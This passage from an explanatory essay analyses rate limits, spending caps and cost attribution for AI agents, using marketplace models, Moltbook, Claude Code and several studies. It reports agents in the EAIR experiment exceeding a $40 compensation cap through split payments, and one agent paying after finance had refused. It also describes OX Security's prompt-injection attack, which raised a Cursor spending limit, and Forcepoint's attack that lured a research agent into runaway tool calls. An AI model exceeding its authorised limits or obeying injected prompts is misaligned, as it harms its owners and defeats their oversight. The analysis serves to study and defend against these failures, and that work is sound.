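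The break-even limit equals the careful agent's daily earnings divided by what the flooding agent expects to earn per action, here $4 ÷ $0.01. If flooding agents improve so that 4% of their messages succeed, the break-even limit falls from 400 to 100, and a limit of 100 no longer puts them at a disadvantage. Such improvement is likely, because an agent limited to 100 actions can earn more only by raising its earnings per action. The operator may welcome this if agents improve by choosing listings well, but the limit could also select for agents that lie to sellers more convincingly.

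Some harmful agents never reach the limit. An agent that advertises a nonexistent sofa and collects a $300 deposit may need only three messages. The limit even helps such an agent slightly, because holding back the flooding agents lowers the average it has to beat, initially from $4.60 to $3.70.

An agent can also escape a rate limit by repeating itself slowly. One that asks a seller the same question every 15 minutes sends 96 messages a day, just under the limit, and can continue indefinitely. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found that the most prolific agent on Moltbook made 10,235 posts in 60 days, roughly one every eight minutes. A per-minute limit would be very unlikely to catch an agent posting at that pace.

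### Denser messages and legitimate bulk users

Agents that can't send more messages may put more into each one. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) makes this argument about institutions where people review AI-assisted work, such as patent offices and academic journals. Once an institution limits the number of submissions, applicants can gain only by making each submission broader, and AI makes the extra pages, claims and references easy to write. The number of submissions then looks under control while the reviewers' work keeps growing. In the marketplace, an agent limited to 100 messages could put ten offers in each.

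Naito cites evidence from fees rather than limits. After the European Patent Office began charging for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where patent offices charge for claims but effectively not for length, specifications have grown longer for two decades. Most of that growth happened before people could draft with language models, so it could be much faster now.

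Limits also hurt people with good reasons to act often. At 100 actions a day, a charity shop would need a month to list 3,000 donated items. The operator could give verified shops a higher limit, but somebody would have to decide who qualifies. Bulk users may also contest limits. In 2007 the US Patent and Trademark Office adopted a rule that capped the claims an applicant could make as of right at 25, with no more than five independent claims. Opponents challenged the rule in court, and the office rescinded it in 2009.

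### How long a limit keeps working

Even a well-chosen limit may become inadequate if activity keeps growing. Naito models the total load on reviewers as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes to review. If the load grows at a rate g each year, it is (1 + g)^t times its starting level after t years. It eventually exceeds the reviewers' capacity unless that capacity grows at the same compound rate.

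Suppose an institution cuts the load once by a fraction s, for example by raising its entry requirements. Growth continues from the lower level, and the load is back where it started when (1 + g)^t = 1/(1 − s). If the reviewers' capacity stays constant, the cut therefore delays overload by

years gained = ln(1/(1 − s)) ÷ ln(1 + g)

Halving a load that doubles every year delays the point at which it exceeds review capacity by ln 2 ÷ ln 2, or one year. At 30% annual growth, a permanent 95% cut delays it by 11.4 years, and doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years. If capacity also grows steadily, a cut produces a somewhat longer delay, but the benefit is still logarithmic.

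Slowing the growth works better. An institution that could handle four times its present load will be overloaded in two years if the load doubles every year, in about 3.4 years if it grows by 50% a year, and never if it stops growing.

Limits on verified people can slow growth in this way, so they should last longer than a one-off cut. Naito's example is the preprint server arXiv, which in 2026 limited each submitter to two submissions a month. However easy writing becomes, a thousand submitters can send at most 2,000 papers a month. If identity checks keep them from evading the limit by opening more accounts, the load can keep growing only if each paper takes longer to review or more people submit.

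Naito gives little weight to growth in the number of people. In the main simulation, Naito assumes that a limit keeps submissions to at most twice their initial number. That assumption may be reasonable for patent applicants but is doubtful for a new marketplace. If the number of owners doubles every year, a per-owner limit still allows traffic to double every year.

The simulation compares three strategies across 100,000 combinations of assumed values. The first only strengthens review, such as by hiring and training. The second adds a limit on submissions per verified person. The third also makes unusually heavy submissions more burdensome to submit, using a score based on countable features such as pages, claims and references. A submission at twice the usual level on three equally weighted features scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Under one version of the scheme, the person submitting it would have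 to wait eight times a base period at an office that checks identity. Naito includes the wait only to show that such a scheme is possible and does not recommend it.

Load first exceeded capacity after a median of five years under each of the first two strategies and eight years under the third. The extra time depends heavily on how quickly submitters learn to get around the score. If the score's effect wears off within about six years, the third strategy outlasts the first in fewer than half of the runs. When the time needed to review each submission did not increase, the limit alone kept load within capacity for all thirty years.

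These figures follow from assumptions rather than data. Naito assumes that reviewers' capacity grows linearly while the load compounds, and that running the limits takes some resources away from hiring. In the main runs, the number of submissions grows by 10% to 27% a year and the time per submission by 10% to 40%, though there is no direct evidence for the second range. The model also leaves out any extra material that submitters pack into each submission because of the limit, so it probably overstates the benefit of limits somewhat.

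It applies to settings where mistakes are serious, no mechanical check can find them, a person must answer for the result and anyone may submit. Second-hand sellers fit this description only loosely because, although their time for reading messages hardly grows, most bad messages do them little harm and software can filter many of them.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026, and accounts of its early rate limits conflict. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) states that no rate limit prevented an operator from posting thousands of times a minute. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 archived copies of the platform's instruction files and found a limit, dating from 31 January, of 100 comments a day with 20 seconds between comments.

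Both accounts can be right, because the January limit covered comments but not posts. On the day the limit appeared, one account published 4,999 posts in a single minute, according to a report by 10a Labs that *No Agent's Land* reproduces. The limit also applied to each agent separately, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* found no limit on registering agents. The platform's 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each. A limit in an instruction file binds only the agents that follow the file, unless the server also enforces it. The refusals in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* suggest that Moltbook's server did enforce some limits, at least by the time of that study.

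Zerhoudi and colleagues found no effect of the comment limit in the platform's overall data, perhaps because a rush of new agents obscured it. A second rule had a much clearer effect. From 8 February, Moltbook allowed new agents only three posts, twenty comments and one new community in their first 24 hours. Average first-day actions per agent fell by 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0. Posts fell only from 3.8 to 3.6, so nearly all of the drop was in other activity such as comments. The average of 3.6 posts is still above the limit of three, which suggests that enforcement was incomplete or that the researchers and the platform counted the first day differently.

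The number of new agents rose from 24,478 in the week before the rule to 68,629 in the week after. Although the rule restricted each agent, newcomers' first-day posts rose from about 93,000 to about 245,000, based on the average number of posts per new agent.

The rule may not account for the whole 88% fall either. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, recorded 57,113 posts on 9 February, the day after the rule took effect. Moltbook later deleted 89% of them, mostly spam from accounts trying to mint cryptocurrency. Such accounts have little reason to comment, so the average could have fallen partly because different agents were joining.

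The posts that survived from those few days had a median length of 678 characters, compared with 486 for earlier posts. The increase is consistent with limits leading to denser posts, but Chen and colleagues suggest that casual participants had left. Removing the spam did not revive discussion. The average number of comments per post fell from 31.7 in the platform's first phase to 1.7 by mid-February.

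Moltbook also changed how often agents acted by editing the instructions they downloaded. On 5 February it told them to check in every 30 minutes instead of every four hours, and the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32% as posts grew faster than comments. Around 1 March it told agents not to post just because some time had passed. Daily posts fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616, although the data cover only four days after the change. The new instruction seems to have reduced total posts more than any limit did, but an owner who wants to flood the site can ignore it.

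These studies measure behaviour and don't record whether owners dropped or copied agents because of the limits. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the platform still had about 10,000 new posts a day but only a few tens of new active agents. Fading interest probably explains the small number of new agents better than the limits do.

### Claude Code

The limits on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, apply to the owner's subscription rather than to each agent. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits starting in late August. It expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers and mentioned one customer who had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan (announcement quoted in Willison, 2025). VentureBeat's *Anthropic Throttles Claude Rate Limits, Devs Call Foul* adds that some people were sharing or reselling accounts,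 and that others ran Claude around the clock, which reduced capacity for everyone.

Most subscribers to the Max 20x plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week with Sonnet 4 and 24 to 40 hours a week with Opus 4. Since a week has 168 hours, the Sonnet allowance let them run one agent continuously. It mainly restricted people who ran several at once. If one of their agents wasted tokens, it used up allowance that the others could have used, so the limit gave them a reason to keep the efficient ones.

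Anthropic tightened its rules further in 2026. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported in April that the company had introduced five-hour session caps at peak times and was moving outside agent tools to separate billing. In May, Anthropic let subscribers use tools such as OpenClaw again, but only with a separate monthly credit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes how customers objected and OpenAI took the opportunity to attract heavy users to its own coding agent, Codex. A limit at one provider can therefore move heavy agents to another without reducing their number.

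Other changes loosened the limits as computing capacity grew. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced doubled five-hour limits, an end to the peak-time reductions, and access to more than 300 megawatts of new capacity. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) temporarily raised the weekly limits by 50%. Saini (2026) reported in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* that a permanent 25% rise was due to follow on 14 September. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, i nuovi limiti d’uso sono in realtà più bassi* pointed out that this rise was measured from the original level, so the new limits would be about 17% below the promotional ones (1.25 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.83).

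Anthropic seems to have set these limits mainly based on its computing capacity and what customers would accept. None of the announcements includes figures on whether the service became more reliable or which agents people stopped running.

### The National Institutes of Health

In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, announced that from 25 September it would accept no more than six applications per calendar year from any principal investigator, the named researcher who leads a project. Some investigators had been submitting large numbers of applications, and the agency suspected that they had used AI to write some of them.

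The same policy rules out applications that AI has substantially written. The limit of six applications is much easier to enforce, because staff can count applications but can't reliably tell whether AI wrote them. An investigator can't get a second allowance by opening another account, but could still ask a colleague to lead an extra application. If Naito is right about denser submissions, the six applications each investigator sends should also become longer or more ambitious.

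## Spending caps

A rate limit counts cheap and expensive actions the same. SD Times points out that an agent in a slow retry loop can stay within every rate limit while wasting money for hours. A spending cap would catch this agent because it tracks total spending.

### Consumption and payments

Agents use model tokens and tools that their owners pay for, and some also pay other people. A cap on one kind of spending doesn't limit the other. The bicycle-hunting agent could stay within a cap of $1 a day on tokens and tools and still pay $900 for a bicycle worth $150. A limit on purchases alone would prevent this, but the agent could still use $900 of tokens while searching.

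Gateways can enforce caps on consumption. Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, lets customers of its gateway set dollar budgets by user, team, application, model or provider. Once spending reaches the budget, the gateway blocks further requests or, if the customer prefers, sends them to a cheaper model. If a company gives each agent its own identity, it can also cap one that is out of control without affecting the rest.

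Caps on payments need something that other people can check, because the money leaves the owner's systems. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed records called mandates, one for what the agent buys and a linked one for the payment. PayPal, describing AP2's mandates, explains that an owner who won't be present can approve a budget, product categories or timing in advance. Eco describes how the current version checks a purchase. For the bicycle, it might go like this:

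1. The owner signs an "open" mandate for one bicycle at up to $150. It includes the agent's public key, which ties the authority to that agent, and it expires as soon as the task allows.
2. The agent finds a bicycle for $140 and signs a "closed" mandate for that bicycle at that price.
3. The agent presents both mandates, and the parties responsible for verification check the closed one against every condition in the open one.
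4. If the purchase passes, an ordinary payment system moves the money. AP2 itself moves none.

The mandates can also serve as evidence if the buyer and seller later disagree. But a signature proves only what the owner allowed, and somebody still has to track how much the agent has spent. An owner who signs three mandates for $150 each has authorised $450, even if the household can afford only $200.

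### Alerts and hard stops

An alert notifies the owner that spending has reached a threshold but doesn't stop the agent. A hard stop blocks further spending. Google Cloud offers both in one product, which sends notices at 50%, 80% and 100% of a budget and pauses the service at 100%. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, the service restarts when the next budget period begins, usually on the first of the month, unless someone lifts the cap sooner.

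An owner might want a hard stop in case of theft. In February 2026, someone stole a small software company's API key, a secret code that lets a program use a service at the account holder's expense. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* relays the developer's account from Reddit, which says the company usually spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models and the thief ran up $82,314.44 in 48 hours. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* adds that the company was a three-person team in Mexico and that Google held customers responsible for securing their own keys. The developer argued that Google should have halted the charges automatically, since no normal business grows that fast in two days.

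About a month later, Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, announced monthly spending caps for individual Gemini projects. PPC Land reports that the caps act after a delay of about ten minutes, during which the customer pays for any overspending.

The amount an account can overspend is roughly its rate of spending multiplied by the delay. The thief spent an average of $28.58 a minute, so a $200 cap would have triggered after about seven minutes, and the ten-minute delay would have added another $286. The total of $486 is less than 1% of the actual bill but more than twice the cap. Google Cloud advises customers to set their caps slightly below their real limits, but that would not have been enough here. Adding a rate limit of $1 a minute would have helped more, because the overrun could not then have exceeded $10.

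Alerts arrive with the same delay, and someone still has to read them before acting. TechRadar describes a solo developer who revoked a stolen key within minutes of receiving a billing alert, but the charges had already reached $15,400 because Google's billing system lagged behind actual use. AWS recommends watching signals available before the bill, such as model tokens per session and the frequency of tool calls.

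A hard cap on a whole project pauses useful agents along with the runaway one, and it may leave jobs half finished. AWS therefore prefers to slow agents gradually as they approach a budget, and to ask a person to approve further spending.

### Overruns without a thief

Overruns often happen without any theft. *I spent $200 a month to SEO-poison Google search results* (Yue, 2026) describes a demonstration website where a language model invented each page as a visitor opened it. Google's search crawler, a program that follows links to index the web, visited the site. Every page it opened contained newly invented links, so it never ran out of pages, and Yue paid for each one. In July this used about $20 of Gemini tokens a day, and Yue noticed only when a $600 bill arrived. A cap of $1 a day would have limited the month's bill to about $31.

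The security company Forcepoint demonstrated a deliberate version, according to SC Media. A simulated research agent consulted a source that an attacker had filled with "related topics", each of which led to more. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls, which cost $10. A second agent had a call budget, a limit on how deep it could follow topics, and a "circuit breaker" that ended the run when tasks multiplied too quickly. It made one call, which cost $0.02.

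Forcepoint chose both the price of $0.02 per call and the 500-call ceiling at which the unprotected agent stopped, so the resulting 500-to-1 ratio is not an estimate of how much such limits save. The source was simulated too, and Forcepoint had not seen this attack in real use. The demonstration also doesn't show how well the protected agent could do research that legitimately requires many calls.

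Costs can also build up when no single request is expensive. SC Media quotes an example from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks. As an agent's context grows, the cost of each turn may rise from about $0.001 to about $0.50 by the hundredth turn. If the cost rises steadily, the whole session costs about $25, and ten such sessions cost about $250, even though every request stays within its own budget. A cap therefore needs to cover the whole session, and preferably all of an owner's sessions.

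Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026) suggests that overruns are common, though Cognizant sells consulting on such problems. In its survey of people who manage technology spending at large companies, 97% reported that an agent session had exceeded its expected cost or activity. A single such session was enough to count, so a more useful figure is the 36% who reported a material effect on their budget or operations. Only 32% had software that automatically stops an agent stuck in a loop.

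Android Authority's *A company spent $500 million in one month* repeats an Axios report about an unnamed company that had failed to limit its employees' use of Claude. This is the largest reported overrun and one of the hardest to check. The article does not separate spending by agents from other use.

### Two agents and one balance

Even a cap with no billing delay can fail when agents work in parallel. Suppose two agents share a balance of $10, and each is about to start a job that costs $9. If they check the balance at the same moment, both see $10 and go ahead, spending $18 in total. Fifty agents doing the same could spend $450.

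To prevent this, a gateway can set money aside before a job starts, much as a hotel places a hold on a guest's card:

1. **Reserve.** The first agent asks for up to $9. The gateway checks that the amount is available and sets it aside, in a single operation that no other request can interrupt. That leaves $1.
2. **Run.** The first agent starts its job. When the second agent asks for $9, the gateway refuses or makes it wait.
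3. **Settle.** The first job turns out to cost $6, and the gateway records that amount as spent.
4. **Release.** The gateway returns the unused $3. There is now $4 available, and the second agent can start any job that fits within it.

At any moment, the money available for new jobs is

available = cap − spent − reserved

The gateway accepts a job only if its estimated cost is no more than the available amount, so spending and reservations together never exceed the cap. Final spending also stays within the cap as long as no job costs more than the gateway reserved for it.

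That last condition is hard to guarantee because the length of a model's answer, unlike its price per token, isn't known in advance. The gateway can set a maximum length and reserve enough money to pay for an answer that long. For a job with many steps, it may be easier to reserve money for one step at a time, although the agent might then run out halfway through.

Cautious estimates leave money unused. If agents reserve $9 but usually spend $3, a balance of $10 supports only one job at a time when it could usually pay for three. Reservations also have to expire, because an agent that crashes will never settle its reservation. If they expire too soon, the gateway may reserve the same money for a second agent while the first is still spending it.

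An owner who follows AWS's advice and sets budgets for each cycle, task and day has to reserve the money for a job in all three budgets, because a job that fits within the task's budget may still exceed what remains of the day's budget.

### A cap that nothing enforces

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested a shared cap that existed only as a written policy. EAIR is a toolkit for studying how agents within one organisation can break its rules together. Five agents, working in support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation, dealt with complaints from the same customer over twelve simulated days.

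Each of the five agents could pay the customer once, and payments of up to $20 needed no approval. Larger payments went to a sixth agent in finance, which rejected requests by default. Company policy capped compensation at $40 per customer per quarter, but five payments of $20 would total $100.

The cap appeared in an employee handbook, which agents could find only by searching the company's documents. The handbook also forbade splitting payments to get around the cap. No software enforced either rule. Agents could look up earlier payments, but the records didn't include a total. Checking them took six simulated minutes, and the target for handling a whole complaint was six to ten. Customer satisfaction went up if an agent paid enough and down if it paid nothing. Another model played the customer, who asked each agent for money without mentioning what the others had paid.

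Ma and colleagues did the experiment with ten models under two levels of pressure to meet performance targets. They ran each combination three times, for 60 episodes in all.

| | Mild pressure | Strong pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total compensation above $40 | 22 | 26 | 48 |
| Above $40 through payments of $20 or less by at least two agents | 21 | 26 | 47 |
| Average total compensation | $62.83 | $71.96 | about $67 |
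| Average number of agents that paid | 3.70 | 3.93 | 3.82 |

The paper's main result is 47 violations in 60 episodes, or 78.3%, while an appendix counts 48 episodes over the $40 cap. Ma and colleagues were studying harm from combined actions, so the main result counts an episode only if at least two agents paid and no payment exceeded $20. The remaining episode, under mild pressure, must have included a payment above $20. Each agent could pay only once, so with smaller payments it would have taken at least three agents to exceed $40, and the episode would have counted as a violation.

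Half of the models exceeded the cap in all six of their episodes. The two best-performing models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol, exceeded it in two of six. In one episode, three agents had paid $15, $20 and $5, which used up the $40 cap. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10. The service recovery agent then read the new total of $50 and paid $15 more.

Agents rarely knew about the cap. In 33 of the 48 episodes that went over it, the agent that exceeded the cap could already see how much the customer had received. It had searched the policy in only six, and it explicitly acknowledged the cap in one. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well agents would obey a cap stated in their instructions. The hidden policy, the time pressure, the rewards for paying and the persistent customer all made overspending more likely, so 78% is not an estimate of how often overspending happens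 in real companies.

The repair put the cap into the payment software. Before sending a payment, the software now adds it to everything the customer has received that quarter from any agent, and blocks it if the total would exceed $40. The total never exceeded $40 in 20 new episodes.

All 20 retests used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had done best before the repair. If it had kept exceeding the cap in a third of episodes, the chance of 20 in a row without a violation would be about 1 in 3,000. This result is also expected, because the software now blocks any payment that would break the cap, whatever the model decides. The agents themselves had not become more careful. In some retests, an agent paid compensation even though finance had already refused a colleague's request for it, though the total stayed below $40.

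The customer's complaints arrived one after another, so a running total was enough. If several agents had paid at the same moment, the software would also have needed to reserve the money.

A cap enforced by software may still fail if the wrong people can change it. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company’s entire Cursor budget in one sitting* describes how a developer at the security company OX Security used up the company's monthly budget for Cursor, an AI coding tool, within hours. After a warning about the limit, the developer discovered that the settings let any team member raise it to more than $1 million. Cursor's documentation stated that administrators could increase the limit, and OX's administrator received no notice of the change.

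OX Security then built an attack from this flaw. One malicious link planted a prompt in a user's Cursor chat and raised the company's limit, and a second started an endless series of requests. Someone might therefore trick an agent that can access its owner's billing settings into removing its own cap.

### What a cap does to flooding

Suppose every action in the marketplace example now costs $0.005 in model tokens and tool calls. A flooding agent then spends $5 of its daily $10 and keeps $5, while a careful agent spends 2.5 cents of its $4 and keeps about $3.98. Flooding is still more profitable, but by a much smaller margin, so it would take about sixteen rounds to reach 81% of the population, compared with four when actions were free.

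A daily cap reduces a flooding agent's profit without affecting a careful agent. At $0.005 per action, a $1 cap allows 200 actions, which earn $2 on average, for a profit of $1. The population in the table again starts with 10 flooding agents and 90 careful ones.

| Daily cap per agent | Flooding agent's daily actions | Flooding agent's daily profit | Flooding share after four rounds | Daily actions by 100 agents after four rounds |
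|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $5.00 | 22% | about 22,000 |
| $4.50 | 900 | $4.50 | 15% | about 14,000 |
| $3 | 600 | $3.00 | 3.5% | about 2,600 |
| $1 | 200 | $1.00 | 0.04% | about 510 |

A flooding agent earns $2 for every $1 it spends, so its profit equals the cap. The cap has to be below $3.98 to reverse the spread of flooding, and a cap of $5 or more has no effect.

At $0.005 per action, a $1 cap is the same as a limit of 200 actions a day. If the price fell to $0.002, the same $1 would buy 500 actions and leave a profit of $4, slightly more than a careful agent makes. Token prices have been falling. In IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, an economist at the expense-management company Ramp attributes a recent slowdown in companies' AI spending mostly to lower prices, since the companies were using more tokens than before. An operator would have to lower a dollar cap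 regularly for it to keep restricting flooding.

The example also assumes that careful actions cost no more than careless ones. An agent that reads twenty listings and compares prices before each offer might spend $0.50 per action. Without a cap, it would spend $2.50 a day and make a profit of $1.50. A $1 cap would allow it only two actions, which would earn $1.60 on average and leave a profit of $0.60. The flooding agent would still make $1 and keep spreading. The cap would narrow the flooding agent's advantage, but a rate limit of 100 actions a day would remove it by cutting that agent's profit to $0.50 without restricting the careful agent.

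### Which agents benefit

A spending cap protects an agent's owner from ruin by limiting how much the agent can lose, but it can also keep a reckless agent running. Suppose a flooding agent makes $5 on 99 days out of 100, then gets stuck in a loop and loses $1,000 on the other day. It loses an average of $5.05 a day, so its owner would eventually drop it. With a daily cap of $20, the bad day costs only $20, and the agent makes an average of $4.75 a day. That is more than a careful agent makes, so other owners have a reason to copy it. A cap that is too loose to restrict flooding on a normal day may therefore help flooding spread by limiting the losses on bad days.

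Tight caps favour agents that do more with less money, if owners respond by replacing the expensive ones. The evidence that they do is mostly indirect. Ramp told IT Brew that it doesn't let employees use the most advanced models for certain tasks that run repeatedly overnight, such as preparing a daily news briefing. Cloudflare's option to switch to a cheaper model has a different effect, because the agent keeps running with the same instructions on a weaker model. In either case, unless owners also check the results, they could end up with cheap agents that do poor work, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' market that charged for tokens.

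When agents share a cap, those that spend first have an advantage. In the EAIR experiment, two $20 payments use up a customer's allowance. With the repair in place, the other three agents cannot pay that customer anything, and their satisfaction scores fall through no fault of their own. A company that kept the agents with the best scores would favour agents that pay early, even if a later complaint deserved the money more.

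Caps also let rivals disable agents. Suppose a seller's agent has a cap of $1 a day and spends $0.005 reading and answering each message. After 200 messages it stops, and genuine buyers get no reply until the next day. One uncapped agent could flood five sellers' agents this way, at a cost of $5. The crawler accidentally ran up Yue's costs in a similar way, though Yue had no cap.

Owners with more money keep much of their advantage. A $1 cap on each agent doesn't stop an owner with $100 from running a hundred flooding agents, which together can take 20,000 actions a day. A cap on each owner would limit this better, provided one owner couldn't pose as several. Providers may also give bigger customers higher limits. Google moves Gemini customers into higher usage tiers based on their total spending and account age, so a new owner with a better agent may start with tighter limits than an established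 competitor.

### Agents that pay their own way

A fixed allowance does little to restrict an agent that can spend what it earns. Suppose the owner gives a flooding agent $1 a day and lets it reinvest its income. On an average day:

- the first $1 pays for 200 actions, which bring in $2;
- that $2 pays for 400 actions, which bring in $4;
- $2 of that pays for another 400 actions, which bring in $4 more.

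The agent has now taken its usual 1,000 actions, and the owner has never put in more than $1. The agent ends the day with $6, which is the original $1 plus the same $5 profit it would have made without a cap.

Luck matters most at the start. At a 1% success rate, an agent has about a 13% chance of failing all of its first 200 actions and having no money left until the next day. Agents that get past this stage soon have more money than the allowance provided. The allowance stops agents that are stuck in a loop and earning nothing, so it selects for agents that make money, whether by finding good bargains or by mass-messaging sellers.

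The agents in the Spore.fun experiment paid for their computing with the proceeds of their own cryptocurrency tokens. A cap on everything an agent consumes would restrict it regardless of where the money came from. But the owner of a profitable agent has little reason to set a cap, and an agent with its own wallet may be able to buy computing from a supplier that doesn't impose one.

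## Cost attribution

A spending cap doesn't count the time sellers lose when an agent floods them with messages. Charging the agent's owner for that time takes three steps. The first is to measure the cost by deciding what a seller's time is worth. The second is to assign the cost to the agent that sent the messages, and then to its owner. In the third, somebody with the power to collect makes the owner pay.

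Any of the three can fail while the others work. A company's bill may show its token spending to the cent but not which agent used the tokens. A marketplace's operator may know which account flooded it but have no way to charge that account.

### Following a call through a chain of agents

Suppose the bicycle-hunting agent hands the price comparison to a helper agent and asks a courier company's agent for a delivery quote. TokenOps, Microsoft's open-source system for controlling the cost of agents, would trace the helper's spending like this:

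1. When the job starts, it gets a run identifier. A run is everything done for one task, from the first model call to the last.
2. A wrapper around the model and tools tags every call with the run, the agent and the step.
3. When the agent delegates work, the identifier goes with it.
4. After each call, the wrapper records the actual cost in a ledger that all the agents share.

The owner can then view the cost as a tree. It might show that $0.90 of a $1.40 run went to the helper, mostly for repeated searches.

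Without the run identifier, costs can't be traced across a run that switches keys or providers, or passes through separate processes or queues. But tags alone can't enforce a shared budget. In Microsoft's test, two agents carried the same run identifier but kept separate counts of spending, so together they could spend twice their $2 budget. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count into the shared ledger.

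Existing standards cover only part of cost attribution. OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what software does, can count tokens for each call and agent but has no field for cost or budget. FOCUS, a standard format for technology bills, reconciles costs after the money is spent.

In 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run by 79%, from $0.068 to $0.014, and the share of runs that finished within budget rose from 67% to 96%. The system also switched agents to cheaper models and stopped loops, so the trials don't show how much of the saving came from attribution. Microsoft acknowledges that TokenOps can't determine whether a run produced a correct answer.

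The courier's agent is harder to trace because it runs on another company's keys and ledger. If it makes a hundred calls to a third company, that company can trace them to the courier but not to the bicycle hunter, unless the courier passes the identifier on. An agent's software could also drop the identifier or copy someone else's. Before anyone can bill based on an identifier, a party that both sides trust has to issue or check it.

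Stock exchanges have such a system. In Canada, traders must go through a licensed broker, and every order carries a unique identifier. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013) explain in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* that the identifier may belong to a licensed person at the broker or to a client whose algorithm connects directly to the exchange.

### Dividing a shared cost

Even with a complete record, someone still has to decide how to divide a cost that several agents caused together. Suppose agents A and B both need a summary of the site's bicycle listings, which costs $6 to produce and which they can share. A then needs $4 of further work and B needs $2. Running A alone would cost $10 and running B alone would cost $8, but running both costs $12.

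One approach charges each agent for the cost it adds when it arrives. That charge depends on which agent arrives first, so the rule averages it over both orders of arrival.

| Order of arrival | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | $10 | $2 |
| B, then A | $4 | $8 |
| Average | $7 | $5 |

This average is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Here it amounts to each agent paying for its own work and half of the summary. It is the only rule with all four of these properties:

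- the charges add up to the total cost;
- two agents that would add the same cost to any group pay the same;
- an agent that never adds any cost pays nothing;
- dividing two bills separately gives the same result as dividing them together.

Also, no agent pays more than it would alone, provided that serving agents together never costs more than serving them separately.

The rule can still reward owners for how they register their agents. If A's owner used two accounts that both needed the summary, three accounts would share its cost at $2 each, so A's owner would pay $8 and B's owner $4. Owners therefore have a reason to pool their agents under one account, which makes it harder to see which agent did what.

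Computing the Shapley value exactly requires the cost of every possible group of agents. Ten agents form 1,023 groups, twenty form over a million, and a hundred form about 10³⁰. Most of these groups have never worked together, so someone would have to estimate their costs. Software can instead sample some of the groups, or some of the orders in which agents could join, and average the results, but halving the typical error takes about four times as many samples.

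### Ranking agents by responsibility

Alqithami (2025) applies similar reasoning to harm instead of money in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (multi-agent systems). The proposed framework keeps a ledger of what each agent observed, did and earned. It links two events if a statistical test finds that one helps to predict the other. This can mislead, since two agents that react to the same price drop may look as if one influenced the other.

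Alqithami first defines responsibility with a Shapley formula, estimated from a sample of groups, and then gives a simpler rule for the working system. Each chain of linked events from an agent's action to the harm has a weight of 0.8 raised to the power of its length. An agent's score is its share of the total weight. If A's action led to an overload in one step and B's did so in three, their chains have weights of 0.8 and 0.512, so A is 61% responsible and B 39%.

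When a running measure of harm drifts too far above its usual level, the system adds up each agent's scores over the last 25 steps and ranks the agents. Its responses then escalate:

1. It reduces the rewards of the most responsible agents for 25 steps, in proportion to their scores.
2. If an agent has triggered two penalties within 100 seconds, it installs a patch that blocks the forbidden actions.
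3. If it suspects collusion, it weakens the communication links between the agents involved.
4. After three separate alerts within five minutes, it freezes learning and shows a human operator what happened.

Alqithami tested the framework on simulated agents that learned by trial and error. The agents played two games, one in which they drew on a limited resource and one in which they contributed to a common fund. Across 324 combinations of settings, with 10 to 100 agents, the framework reduced rule-breaking in 96% of them, by a median of 11.9%. When 10% of the agents misbehaved deliberately, the agent the system ranked most responsible was one of them in 97% of the cases where it produced a score.

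The table shows which parts mattered in the resource game with 50 agents.

| Version | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| No accountability system | 75.4% |
| Detection only | 75.4% |
| Detection and reduced rewards | 75.4% |
| Full system without attribution | 75.4% |
| Patches without reduced rewards | 62.7% |
| Full system | 62.6% |
| Fixed limit on every agent | 0% |

Penalties proportional to responsibility had no effect by themselves in this test, although Alqithami concludes that they are enough to control harm. The reduction in harm came from patching the agents that attribution had identified, and it shrank as the population grew. With 500 agents it was 1.5%, or 4.1% when some of the agents misbehaved deliberately.

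The fixed limit did best because each violation, such as a request above a set size, was easy to recognise on its own. It also left the agents slightly better off overall than the full system did. Attribution should be more useful when every action looks acceptable and only the combination does harm, as when fifty purchasing agents buy at once, but neither game tested this.

A marketplace can restrict or ban somebody else's language-model agent or charge its owner, but it can't change the agent's rewards or patch it. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) warn that an owner can get rid of an agent's bad record by releasing a slightly modified copy. They add that harsh penalties may make agents too cautious to cooperate even when it would be useful. Attaching the record to the owner would deal with the first problem, as long as the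 owner can't easily take a new identity.

### Charging for harm to other people

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that a tax equal to the harm an activity does to other people would make whoever causes the harm take it into account. In the marketplace, a Pigouvian charge on a message would equal the cost it imposes on the seller. If reading a message takes ten seconds and sellers value their time at $18 an hour, the charge would be $0.05.

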